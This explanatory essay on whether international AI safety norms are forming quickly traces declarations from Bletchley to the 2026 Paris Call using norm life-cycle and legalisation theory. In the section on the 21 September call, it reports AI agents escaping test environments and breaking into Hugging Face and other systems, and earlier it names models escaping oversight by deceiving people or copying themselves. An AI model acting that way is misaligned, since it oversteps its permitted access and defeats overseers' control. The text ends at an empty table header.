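# Are international AI norms forming quickly, and how do voluntary commitments become diplomatic ones?

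## What an international norm is and how a promise becomes binding

International AI norms are shared expectations about how states, and the companies under their authority, should build and use artificial intelligence. Most texts that try to express such norms for AI safety date from 2023 or later. In that time, scientists have proposed limits on dangerous systems, AI companies have made public promises about testing their own models, and governments have endorsed declarations at a series of summits and in older bodies such as the G7 and the United Nations. Nearly all of these are voluntary commitments, which no law requires and which carry no penalty if broken. Some of their content has since moved into legislation, official codes and texts that diplomats negotiated line by line.

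Some observers think this record shows norms forming unusually quickly. Others see a growing number of declarations but no change in how companies and armed forces behave, and still others see separate groups of states building rival norms. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about what counts as a norm and what counts as binding. Political scientists and lawyers had developed usable answers to both questions well before anyone applied them to AI.

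### Texts, beliefs and conduct

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind. For international norms, those actors are mainly states. A norm differs from a habit or a convenience because it has a moral element. Others disapprove when an actor breaks a norm and may praise an actor that keeps it. When a norm is very well established, keeping it draws no reaction because nobody thinks of doing otherwise.

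A norm is a shared belief about what conduct is right or wrong, so it differs from the document that states it and from the conduct it is supposed to produce. Suppose forty governments endorse a declaration that developers should test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Ministers and company directors may still not believe that releasing an untested model would be wrong, and the companies may not run the tests. A government might endorse the declaration out of courtesy to the host, and a company might test thoroughly only because it fears lawsuits, so the declaration and the testing could both exist without the norm.

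Lawyers draw a similar distinction. Ku and Diehl (2009) explain in *International Law* that a rule of customary international law requires both a pattern of state behaviour over time and a sense of legal obligation behind it.

Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, and the best indirect evidence they have is how states and companies justify their actions. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States went to some trouble to explain why it had to keep using landmines in Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes excuses for releasing a model before finishing the promised tests gives evidence that the norm exists, even though the company is breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately keep this measure separate from conduct, because researchers can't find out whether norms change what states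 do if they have already defined norms by what states do.

Excuses are imperfect evidence of a norm, because they are easy to make and a government may offer them to one audience while ignoring others. Norms also vary in strength and can hold in one region but not another, so whether a norm "exists" often has no yes-or-no answer.

### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages, with different people and different motives at each.

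A norm emerges because people push for it. These people, called norm entrepreneurs, act largely from empathy, altruism or belief in the cause, though many also come to see the cause as part of their own interest. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross after an experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 changed his life. He wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral, but the commanders he had to persuade were used to treating captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. A new norm always has to compete with existing norms in this way. Norm entrepreneurs rely mainly on persuasion at this stage, which includes naming and describing the problem in a way that makes people see it differently.

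Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some create one for the purpose, while others use an existing international body, whose other work and staff's professional training affect the norms it promotes. World Bank economists, for instance, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Whichever organisation they use, entrepreneurs must eventually win over governments, and in most cases they also need written international rules that define what counts as a violation. Women's suffrage is an exception, since it spread widely before any such rules existed.

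In a norm cascade, once enough states have adopted a norm, others follow faster and without pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that early adopters, international organisations and campaign networks actively press the remaining states through praise and censure, and sometimes through material rewards and penalties. They therefore find other scholars' comparison to contagion too passive. Governments give way because they want to belong, because looking legitimate abroad helps them at home, and because leaders like to think well of themselves. States that feel unsure of their standing may therefore be the most eager to join, and a signature added late in a cascade may reflect a government's wish to belong more than its view of the issue.

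In the final stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote, for example. Much internalisation happens through professions, because training instils values along with technique, and repeated practice turns compliance into habit. An internalised norm is powerful but hard to detect, because people no longer offer the justifications that revealed it earlier.

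### How many states, and which ones

The tipping point comes between a norm's emergence and its cascade, when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, as a rule of thumb, that tipping rarely happens before about one third of all states have adopted the norm. Their two cases are women's suffrage, which twenty states had adopted by 1930, and the campaign against landmines, which sixty states had joined by May 1997. One third of today's 193 UN members is about 64.

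The number of states supporting a norm is not enough, because some states matter more than others. A critical state is one whose absence would compromise the norm's purpose. Britain and France made landmines, so their support in 1997 counted for more than that of a country that neither made nor used them. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to support the norm, however, and the landmine norm cascaded even though the United States refused to join the treaty. By the first criterion, the United States and China are the obvious critical states for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, because the leading developers are there.

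The paper that proposed the one-third figure calls it a tentative hypothesis and says that no theory yet explains why norms tip or predicts when they will. Both of its cases are norms that succeeded, so they cannot show how often a norm wins over a third of the world's states and then stalls.

Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. In the temperance movement, for example, many of the same people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage tried and failed to spread a norm against alcohol. One explanation, which Sikkink developed with Margaret Keck, is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they concern legal equality of opportunity. Others stress clear wording or similarity to norms that people already accept. Richard Price, who studied the taboo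 on chemical weapons, doubts that the nature of the issue decides the outcome, since chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that nobody has banned. If Keck and Sikkink are right, a rule against letting software launch a nuclear weapon has a better chance of spreading than a rule about testing a model for dangerous abilities, because the chain from act to victim is much shorter and has fewer uncertain links.

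### Obligation, precision and delegation

The life cycle describes how widely a norm has spread and how deeply people hold it, but not how binding a particular commitment is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposes three scales for measuring that.

Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds its parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how exactly the wording specifies what the parties must do. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given outsiders, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it. A commitment that is strong on all three is hard law. A written commitment that is weaker on any of them is soft law, and hardening means strengthening it on one or more.

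An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its parties made clear that it was not binding. The G7 scores low on obligation, precision and delegation.

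Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the five authors, use a shorthand for such scores. A capital letter means high, a lowercase letter means moderate and a dash means low, always in the order obligation, precision, delegation. Fully hard law is written {O,P,D}. The table applies the shorthand to an invented promise about testing frontier AI.

| Form the promise takes | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
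| A company writes on its blog that it will test its strongest models responsibly | {–,–,–} | Nobody could say what would break the promise |
| The company publishes a frontier safety framework, a policy that names the tests and the capability threshold, or level of dangerous ability, at which it will halt | {–,P,–} | The content is exact, but the company judges itself and can rewrite the policy |
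| Forty governments endorse a declaration that developers should assess severe risks | {–,–,–} | Agreement among forty governments has cost the promise its detail |
| The same governments agree a common form for test reports and ask an international body to collect and publish them | {–,p,d} | Outsiders can now compare companies, though nobody has to report |
| A law requires risk assessment, and a company that joins an official code is presumed to comply | {o,P,d} | Joining is optional, but the duty behind the code is not |
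| A treaty makes specified tests compulsory, with inspectors and a court whose rulings bind | {O,P,D} | Hard law |

At the third step, the score on these scales falls back to that of the blog post, even though the promise has spread widely, from one company to forty governments. A promise can advance through the life cycle while its legal form stays the same or gets weaker. An observer who tracks spread can therefore call a declaration a breakthrough while another who tracks legal form calls it empty words.

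The fifth step matters because voluntary codes vary widely in how close they are to law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, includes a voluntary code only if it carries a formal presumption of conformity, meaning that following the code counts as meeting a legal duty already in force. The survey excludes interim codes that anticipate a future law.

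A rule can score high on the three scales without being strict or being obeyed. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may reduce their speed, while a precise limit of 55 will not. A vague rule can also become hard law in practice if a strong court decides what it requires, as happened with European competition law. International affairs normally lack such a court, so the states that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of the scales, for much the same reason that Finnemore and Sikkink separated norms from conduct.

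A text with a low score can still matter. Over time, non-binding declarations can change what states expect of one another and help bring about customary law or a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was vague and openly aspirational, but a binding covenant on civil and political rights later spelled out ideas it had only sketched. Rules to protect the ozone layer tightened faster. A loosely worded 1985 convention was followed two years later by a precise protocol, and afterwards by a procedure for dealing with states that fell short.

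### Why states choose soft law

Scholars have never agreed on where soft law begins. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) discusses a leader's public promise, which might be soft law or just politics. The three scales apply to commitments by states or other actors, so one can score a company's promise as well as a leader's. However, Abbott and colleagues draw no sharp line between legal and non-legal arrangements.

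*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) collects reasons from earlier work why states often prefer soft law. Governments can agree on a soft text more quickly and easily, partly because they argue less over words that will not bind them and partly because they can avoid a difficult vote at home. They keep more control over sensitive matters such as security. They can also revise the text as they learn, which matters when nobody knows what the technology will do in two years. Some will promise more than they would in a treaty, since they need not fear a court if they fall short. Companies and campaign groups, which cannot sign treaties, can use soft law directly.

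Hard law has advantages of its own. Breaking it does more damage to a state's reputation and sometimes brings penalties, so a promise in that form is more believable. It often requires a national statute, which people inside the country can use against their own government. It can also set up a body to monitor the parties and settle what unclear terms mean. States therefore tend to choose hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would do serious damage. Advocates of strict AI rules say both conditions hold for advanced AI, so the present reliance on soft law needs some explaining.

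One explanation is that soft law is a step towards binding law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is about controlling the computing power that advanced AI needs, treats soft law as a transitional tool that allows early coordination and builds the trust on which a treaty could later rest. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more weight on domestic lawmaking. Non-binding commitments dominate the field, and the partners treat them as national commitments, but each state still has to write them into its own law. Abbott and Snidal, whose work Shaffer and Pollack summarise, describe three routes to stronger cooperation. States can begin with a vague but binding framework and add detail, begin with a few members and admit more, or begin with a non-binding text and make it binding. They also argue that soft law is often the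 better choice in its own right and need not lead to binding law.

All of this assumes that soft and hard law reinforce each other. Shaffer and Pollack think that scholars have paid too little attention to cases where they conflict. In their account, the outcome depends mainly on whether powerful states agree. If they do, soft texts tend to lead to hard ones, and further soft texts fill in the details. If they disagree, and several international bodies deal with the same subject, each side goes to the body that suits it best and promotes new texts there to weaken the ones it dislikes. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

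Such a contest weakens both soft and hard law. When delegates to a soft-law forum expect its words to be used in a legal dispute, they stop sharing information and start bargaining, so the forum loses the openness that made it useful. Hard law becomes less certain because a state in breach can cite a rival text in its defense.

Shaffer and Pollack trace the trouble to many lawyers' assumption that states want the same deal and fear only that the others will cheat. States frequently want different deals, because whoever adopts someone else's standard has to adjust. Monitoring can ease the fear of cheating, but it can't resolve a dispute over whose tests for AI models the rest of the world should use.

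### Endorsing, signing and ratifying

News reports often say that a country has "signed" an AI declaration. In law the word means something narrower.

A government that endorses a declaration makes a political commitment and accepts that others may hold it to the text, but it takes on no legal duty. Drafters who want this result usually say so explicitly, because lawyers tend to presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. The Helsinki accord specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty, and a 1992 statement on forests had "Non-Legally Binding" in its title.

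Signing a treaty is a first legal step. A state that has signed must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The treaty's other duties apply only once the state has ratified, usually after a vote in its parliament, and enough other states have done so for the treaty to enter into force. Many signatures are never followed by ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty to limit their nuclear arsenals, in 1979, but it never entered into force.

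The only broad treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, shows the difference between signing and ratifying. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its members spent two years on the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, and adopted it in May 2024. The EU, the United States and Britain signed on the same day in September 2024, but of the three only the EU has ratified. The European Parliament gave consent in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported, and the EU ratified on 15 May. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty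 Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page showed 21 signatories and no other ratifications.

The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, before it enters into force (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). The EU is not a member state, so all three of those ratifications are still missing. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a treaty's entry into force can stand in for a norm's tipping point, but a threshold of five is too low for that here.

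The convention is binding, but it also lets its parties choose whether to apply its duties to private firms, the issue that matters most to AI developers. Norway has declared that it will, whereas Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

### The forums

The other forums produce soft law, and the AI summits are the newest of them. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The summits have no founding treaty or fixed membership. The host chooses the theme and drafts the declaration, so the agenda can change a lot from one meeting to the next. Companies attend alongside governments, and some have made their own promises there.

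The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies, with the EU also taking part. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Companies describe how they apply the code through a reporting framework run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies with a large expert staff. The OECD also has its own AI principles, which date from 2019 and have 47 adherents, according to Darapaneni and colleagues. Its recommendations are not binding, but its staff can collect information and compare members, so the recommendations involve slightly more delegation than a summit communiqué does.

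The G20 adds large emerging economies, including China, India and Brazil, and has endorsed AI principles that draw on the OECD's. The United Nations includes almost every state. Resolutions of its General Assembly are generally not binding, though lawyers may cite them as evidence of custom. UN members agreed on a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and they set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance through a resolution of 26 August 2025. China belongs to the UN and the G20 but not to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe, so a text from any of those three starts without the support of one of the states that would matter most to a norm on frontier AI.

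## The view that norms are forming quickly

Until the autumn of 2023, governments had said almost nothing jointly about the dangers of frontier AI. By February 2026, 90 countries had endorsed a single declaration on AI, and 22 leaders called that September for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release. People who think norms are forming quickly point first to this pace. They add that the same few ideas recur in texts by different hosts, in different forums and for different groups of states.

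Several heads of government talk as if agreement already exists. After hosting a meeting on AI safety in November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron said the participants had "a shared understanding of the situation", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of parliament that it was "unbelievable" how fast the issue had grown in importance since he took office in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. UN officials see a longer campaign that is now producing results. A UN chronology begins with Secretary-General António Guterres's 2017 warning to the General Assembly.

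These leaders have a stake in the answer. In the life-cycle model they are norm entrepreneurs, and announcing a consensus is one way to bring it about. But outside observers have reached similar conclusions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion in July 2026 whose participants saw the various forums converging on the same risks. They attributed this partly to two large scientific reports that cover much the same issues.

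Turobov's research group read 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in any passage on governing AI (*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, 2025). Democracies, monarchies and authoritarian states all chaired the group in those years, and each built on its predecessors' wording, even during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Turobov concludes that the G20 has deliberately kept its members' other disputes out of AI governance. The finding is weakened by the fact that every member must accept a G20 communiqué, so hostile language would rarely survive the drafting. Still, it shows that governments on bad terms kept agreeing to common wording on AI for nine years.

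### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intended or not, and that the companies building them bear a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing. The declaration did not define a test or set a deadline, but it was new for the United States and China to endorse the same description of the danger.

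Governments produced two main texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted one of them, the Seoul Declaration, which listed innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. They also backed cooperation among AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods. Britain and the United States had set up the first two institutes only months earlier.

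A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement. They named two kinds of severe risk: a model that gives real help to someone making chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself. They agreed to work towards thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions. This put capability thresholds, until then mainly an idea of researchers and a few companies, into a text that governments endorsed. China took part in the summit but joined neither text.

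### Paris and New Delhi

France, which hosted the summit in February 2025, broadened the agenda. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It covered energy use, the future of work, market concentration and access for poorer countries, and contained much less on severe risks than the Seoul texts did.

The United States and Britain refused to join, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The American government gave no detailed explanation, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. If the justifications governments offer are the best evidence of a norm, the American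 refusal is stronger evidence against one than the British refusal, because Vance questioned the aims of Bletchley. Britain asked for more attention to security, as one would expect from a government that accepted those aims.

The New Delhi summit followed a year later, and counts of its declaration's endorsers differ. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations. Three days after the declaration came out, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had since joined, bringing the total to 91. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list confirms that the United States endorsed the declaration, as did China, Britain and Russia.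 The three G20 countries missing from it are Argentina, South Africa and Türkiye.

Ninety countries are 47 per cent of the UN's members, well above the one third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggest is the tipping point for a norm. But their threshold applies to states that have adopted a particular norm, so it matters what the ninety agreed to. The declaration has seven themes, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists as human capital, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under most of them the governments "take note" of a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on spreading basic AI resources more widely or a shared collection of AI uses that other countries could copy. On security they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text does not cover testing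 before release, incident reporting or capability thresholds.

The declaration was also easy to endorse. The EU's member states received a draft six days before the meeting, in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). Governments later adopted the same text, apart from a few grammar corrections and a blank for the number of countries. So the declaration is better evidence of a shared expectation that poorer countries should benefit from AI than of any norm about dangerous models. The United States endorsed it a year after refusing to endorse an earlier summit text, as supporters of the optimistic view can fairly point out, but this one included no requests of American companies.

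### The first UN Global Dialogue

The summits had always left out most of the world's states. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 members. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international forum on AI where every member state sat with companies, campaign groups and researchers. Its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the UN's scientific panel on AI has a three-year term.

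The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the session. Its four themes were the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between countries with and without it, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights together with human oversight. Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of governance and renewed an earlier appeal for controls on autonomous weapons. The EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

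In the six months before the session, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means help with the skills, computing power and institutions that a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high.

The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so the ranking doesn't measure world opinion. It is still a problem for the view that norms on AI safety are spreading fast, because in the life-cycle model a norm spreads among states, and states were the group that ranked capacity-building first. The scientific panel told the session that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. A government with almost none may see little point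 in rules for machines it will never host. But a state can rank capacity-building first and still care about safety, since it needs its own trained people and computers to check whether a model is safe.

Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were cautiously positive about Geneva. More than one saw it as the first real chance for Global South governments to influence the direction of AI governance. Others found the debate abstract and could not see what would come next.

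### The call of 21 September 2026

The most demanding text so far came together in a few days. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own models during testing. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the chance of that above 10 per cent. Within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports these events.

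Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the AI industry with the arms industry. He told a news agency that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 16 September 2026). Støre was already contacting other leaders. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, replied within ten minutes that Canada would join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland published the appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

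The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), ends with 22 names representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two names, its president and its prime minister, and the Commission has one, its president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also counts 20 countries, but news reports variously mention 22 countries, more than 20 leaders, or the EU and 20 countries. Norway and Finland led the appeal, and the other countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Half of the 20, including Norway and Finland, had not been among the Bletchley signatories.

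The leaders state that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and they make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. The evaluators should be qualified and have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific capacity and to evaluation it can trust.
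- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The third request is new in a text of this kind. The Seoul ministers had wanted to identify the thresholds, while the September leaders asked what states should do when a model crosses one. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the possible institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. In legalisation terms, such a body would greatly increase delegation.

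For now, global oversight is only something to explore. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call creates no agency, sets no threshold and requires no testing. The word "mandatory" is also weaker than it sounds, because it appears in the request to companies and none of the leaders promises a national law requiring companies to test.

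Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Stubb told Politico that the aim was to build momentum until the United States and China joined, and that some safeguards would serve both countries' interests. He would like a UN body modelled on the atomic agency, but left the form open so that distrust of the UN would not block the idea. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown in development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), which retells the interview. Norm entrepreneurs make this kind of compromise when they need more supporters, and the organisers made it only days after the heads of three leading developers had asked for slower progress.

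Other governments went further in the following days. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore said his country gave its support because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then told the General Assembly that the UN should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, the kind of general but binding treaty it had used for climate change. The Irish Times compared this with the position of China, which had not joined the September call but told the Security Council that it wanted a consensus-based global framework for AI governance soon. President Trump, by contrast, promised to oppose any "globalist scheme of control".

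Britain, France, Italy and Poland were also missing from the list at its launch. Most of the countries pushing hardest use advanced AI but do not host its leading developers. Many analysts quoted in the Greek account doubt that a standard-setting body could achieve much without the United States and China.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2025 summit statement. It came out of a meeting of political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). All six countries except France had joined the September call. The American treasury secretary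 and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended the meeting, but their countries did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Few states have joined the Paris Call, so it matters mainly for its detail. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), governments, developers and researchers are to agree a common way of evaluating advanced models, using an existing network of AI safety institutes. The evaluations will focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks, give independent experts the means to evaluate their models and build ways to shut the models down. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on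 who is liable for large-scale harm.

Companies and governments signed the same document here, after making their promises in separate ones at Seoul. The French presidency presented this as a first. Its announcement gave no timetable or penalty, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said afterwards that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

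Britain has chosen the G20 as its route. In September, Burnham promised to use the British presidency of the group in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards, as Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. On 30 November, Burnham gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four parts, which 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* calls guardrails:

1. AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when something is going wrong and step in.
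2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham based the appeal on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. G20 leaders would then adopt the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham conceded that the world could not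 wait that long to act.

The four parts are less demanding than the September call, with no institution, no thresholds and no explicit testing before release. Britain can offer a forum to which both the United States and China belong. If the two agreed to the second and third parts, they would for the first time share a text that sets out how developers should report incidents and submit to outside checks. That agreement is far from certain. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a report by Politico, describes a British government facing both American resistance to international regulation and increasingly grim warnings from the AI companies. Few people knew what form the compact would take, and one senior figure spoke of something close to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition would include fewer states and might leave out the United States and China, the two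 that matter most.

The idea of a compact isn't new to the G20 either. In November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India asked the group for a global compact on AI, according to Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*. It would be based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, and would ban the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. An optimist can read the resemblance between the two proposals as a sign that the Indian and British governments are converging despite their different interests. But the G20 had a year to take up the idea before Burnham raised it again.

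### What recurs, and what repetition can prove

| Text | Who joined | US | China | Britain | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | A joint warning of catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries, EU | Yes | No | Yes | Cooperation among AI safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No | Yes | Named severe risks and the search for thresholds |
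| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | No | Energy, work and market concentration |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary schemes for sharing AI resources |
| September call, 2026 | 20 countries, European Commission | No | No | No | Mandatory testing and a possible institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries, 10 companies | No | No | No | A public repository of test results |

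Four ideas recur in most of this record. The most persistent is that developers should test dangerous models and let outsiders check the results. It appeared in general form at Bletchley, and again in the September call, the Paris Call and the British plan. The second, human control, appears in Modi's proposal, the Geneva agenda and all three of the latest initiatives. The third, incident reporting, became prominent later, mostly in 2026. The fourth, that poorer countries should share in the benefits and the expertise, is the main subject of the New Delhi text, and the September leaders included it in a document about safety. Thresholds appear only in the Seoul ministers' statement and the September call.

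Governments' statements on testing are the optimists' best evidence, because they have become more specific over time. In 2023 governments said that developers had a responsibility to test. In September 2026 leaders wanted testing to be mandatory and evaluators to have sufficient access, and by November the signatories had agreed to publish results in a standard format. The United States stayed out of the last two texts, but its objection is to global governance, and it evidently sees some value in testing. Tanner and colleagues report that the AI centre at its standards agency has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before deployment.

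However, few countries have signed the more precise texts. The September call and the Paris Call together cover 21 countries, about 11 per cent of the UN's members. The more widely endorsed texts are vague. Bletchley and New Delhi are the only two texts that both the United States and China endorsed, and neither specifies a test.

The texts are also not independent of one another. The same officials and scientists move between the meetings, drafters borrow wording that others have already accepted, and five of the six states behind the Paris Call had signed the September call seven weeks earlier. When the same sentence appears in ten declarations, it may reflect the convictions of ten governments or the reuse of one good draft.

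The optimists need evidence that governments and companies repeat these ideas because they feel bound by them. That evidence would come from how they behave when keeping a promise is inconvenient. Britain provided a little in 2025, when it explained staying out of the Paris statement by appealing to concerns that the earlier summits had made common. Trump's speech to the General Assembly is evidence to the contrary, because a president who felt a duty to accept international oversight would have made excuses for avoiding it. Canada and Germany may provide a harder test. Both joined the September call, and both are home to companies that build advanced models (Cohere and Black Forest Labs, respectively). If one of those companies released a powerful model without the tests, its government would have to decide whether to object in public.

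## The view that declarations multiply without changing conduct

Sceptics read the same texts as the optimists but conclude that they have not changed conduct. In 2023 governments asked AI developers to test their models, and they were still asking in September 2026, which suggests that the earlier request had little effect. Sceptics can also point to several assessments of whether companies kept their promises, most of which gave poor marks.

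### Bletchley and the September call compared

The Bletchley governments asked little of developers. Apart from the general responsibility for safety, their main request in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was for "context-appropriate transparency and accountability". The table compares this with the call that the President of the Republic of Finland published nearly three years later.

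| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | September call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
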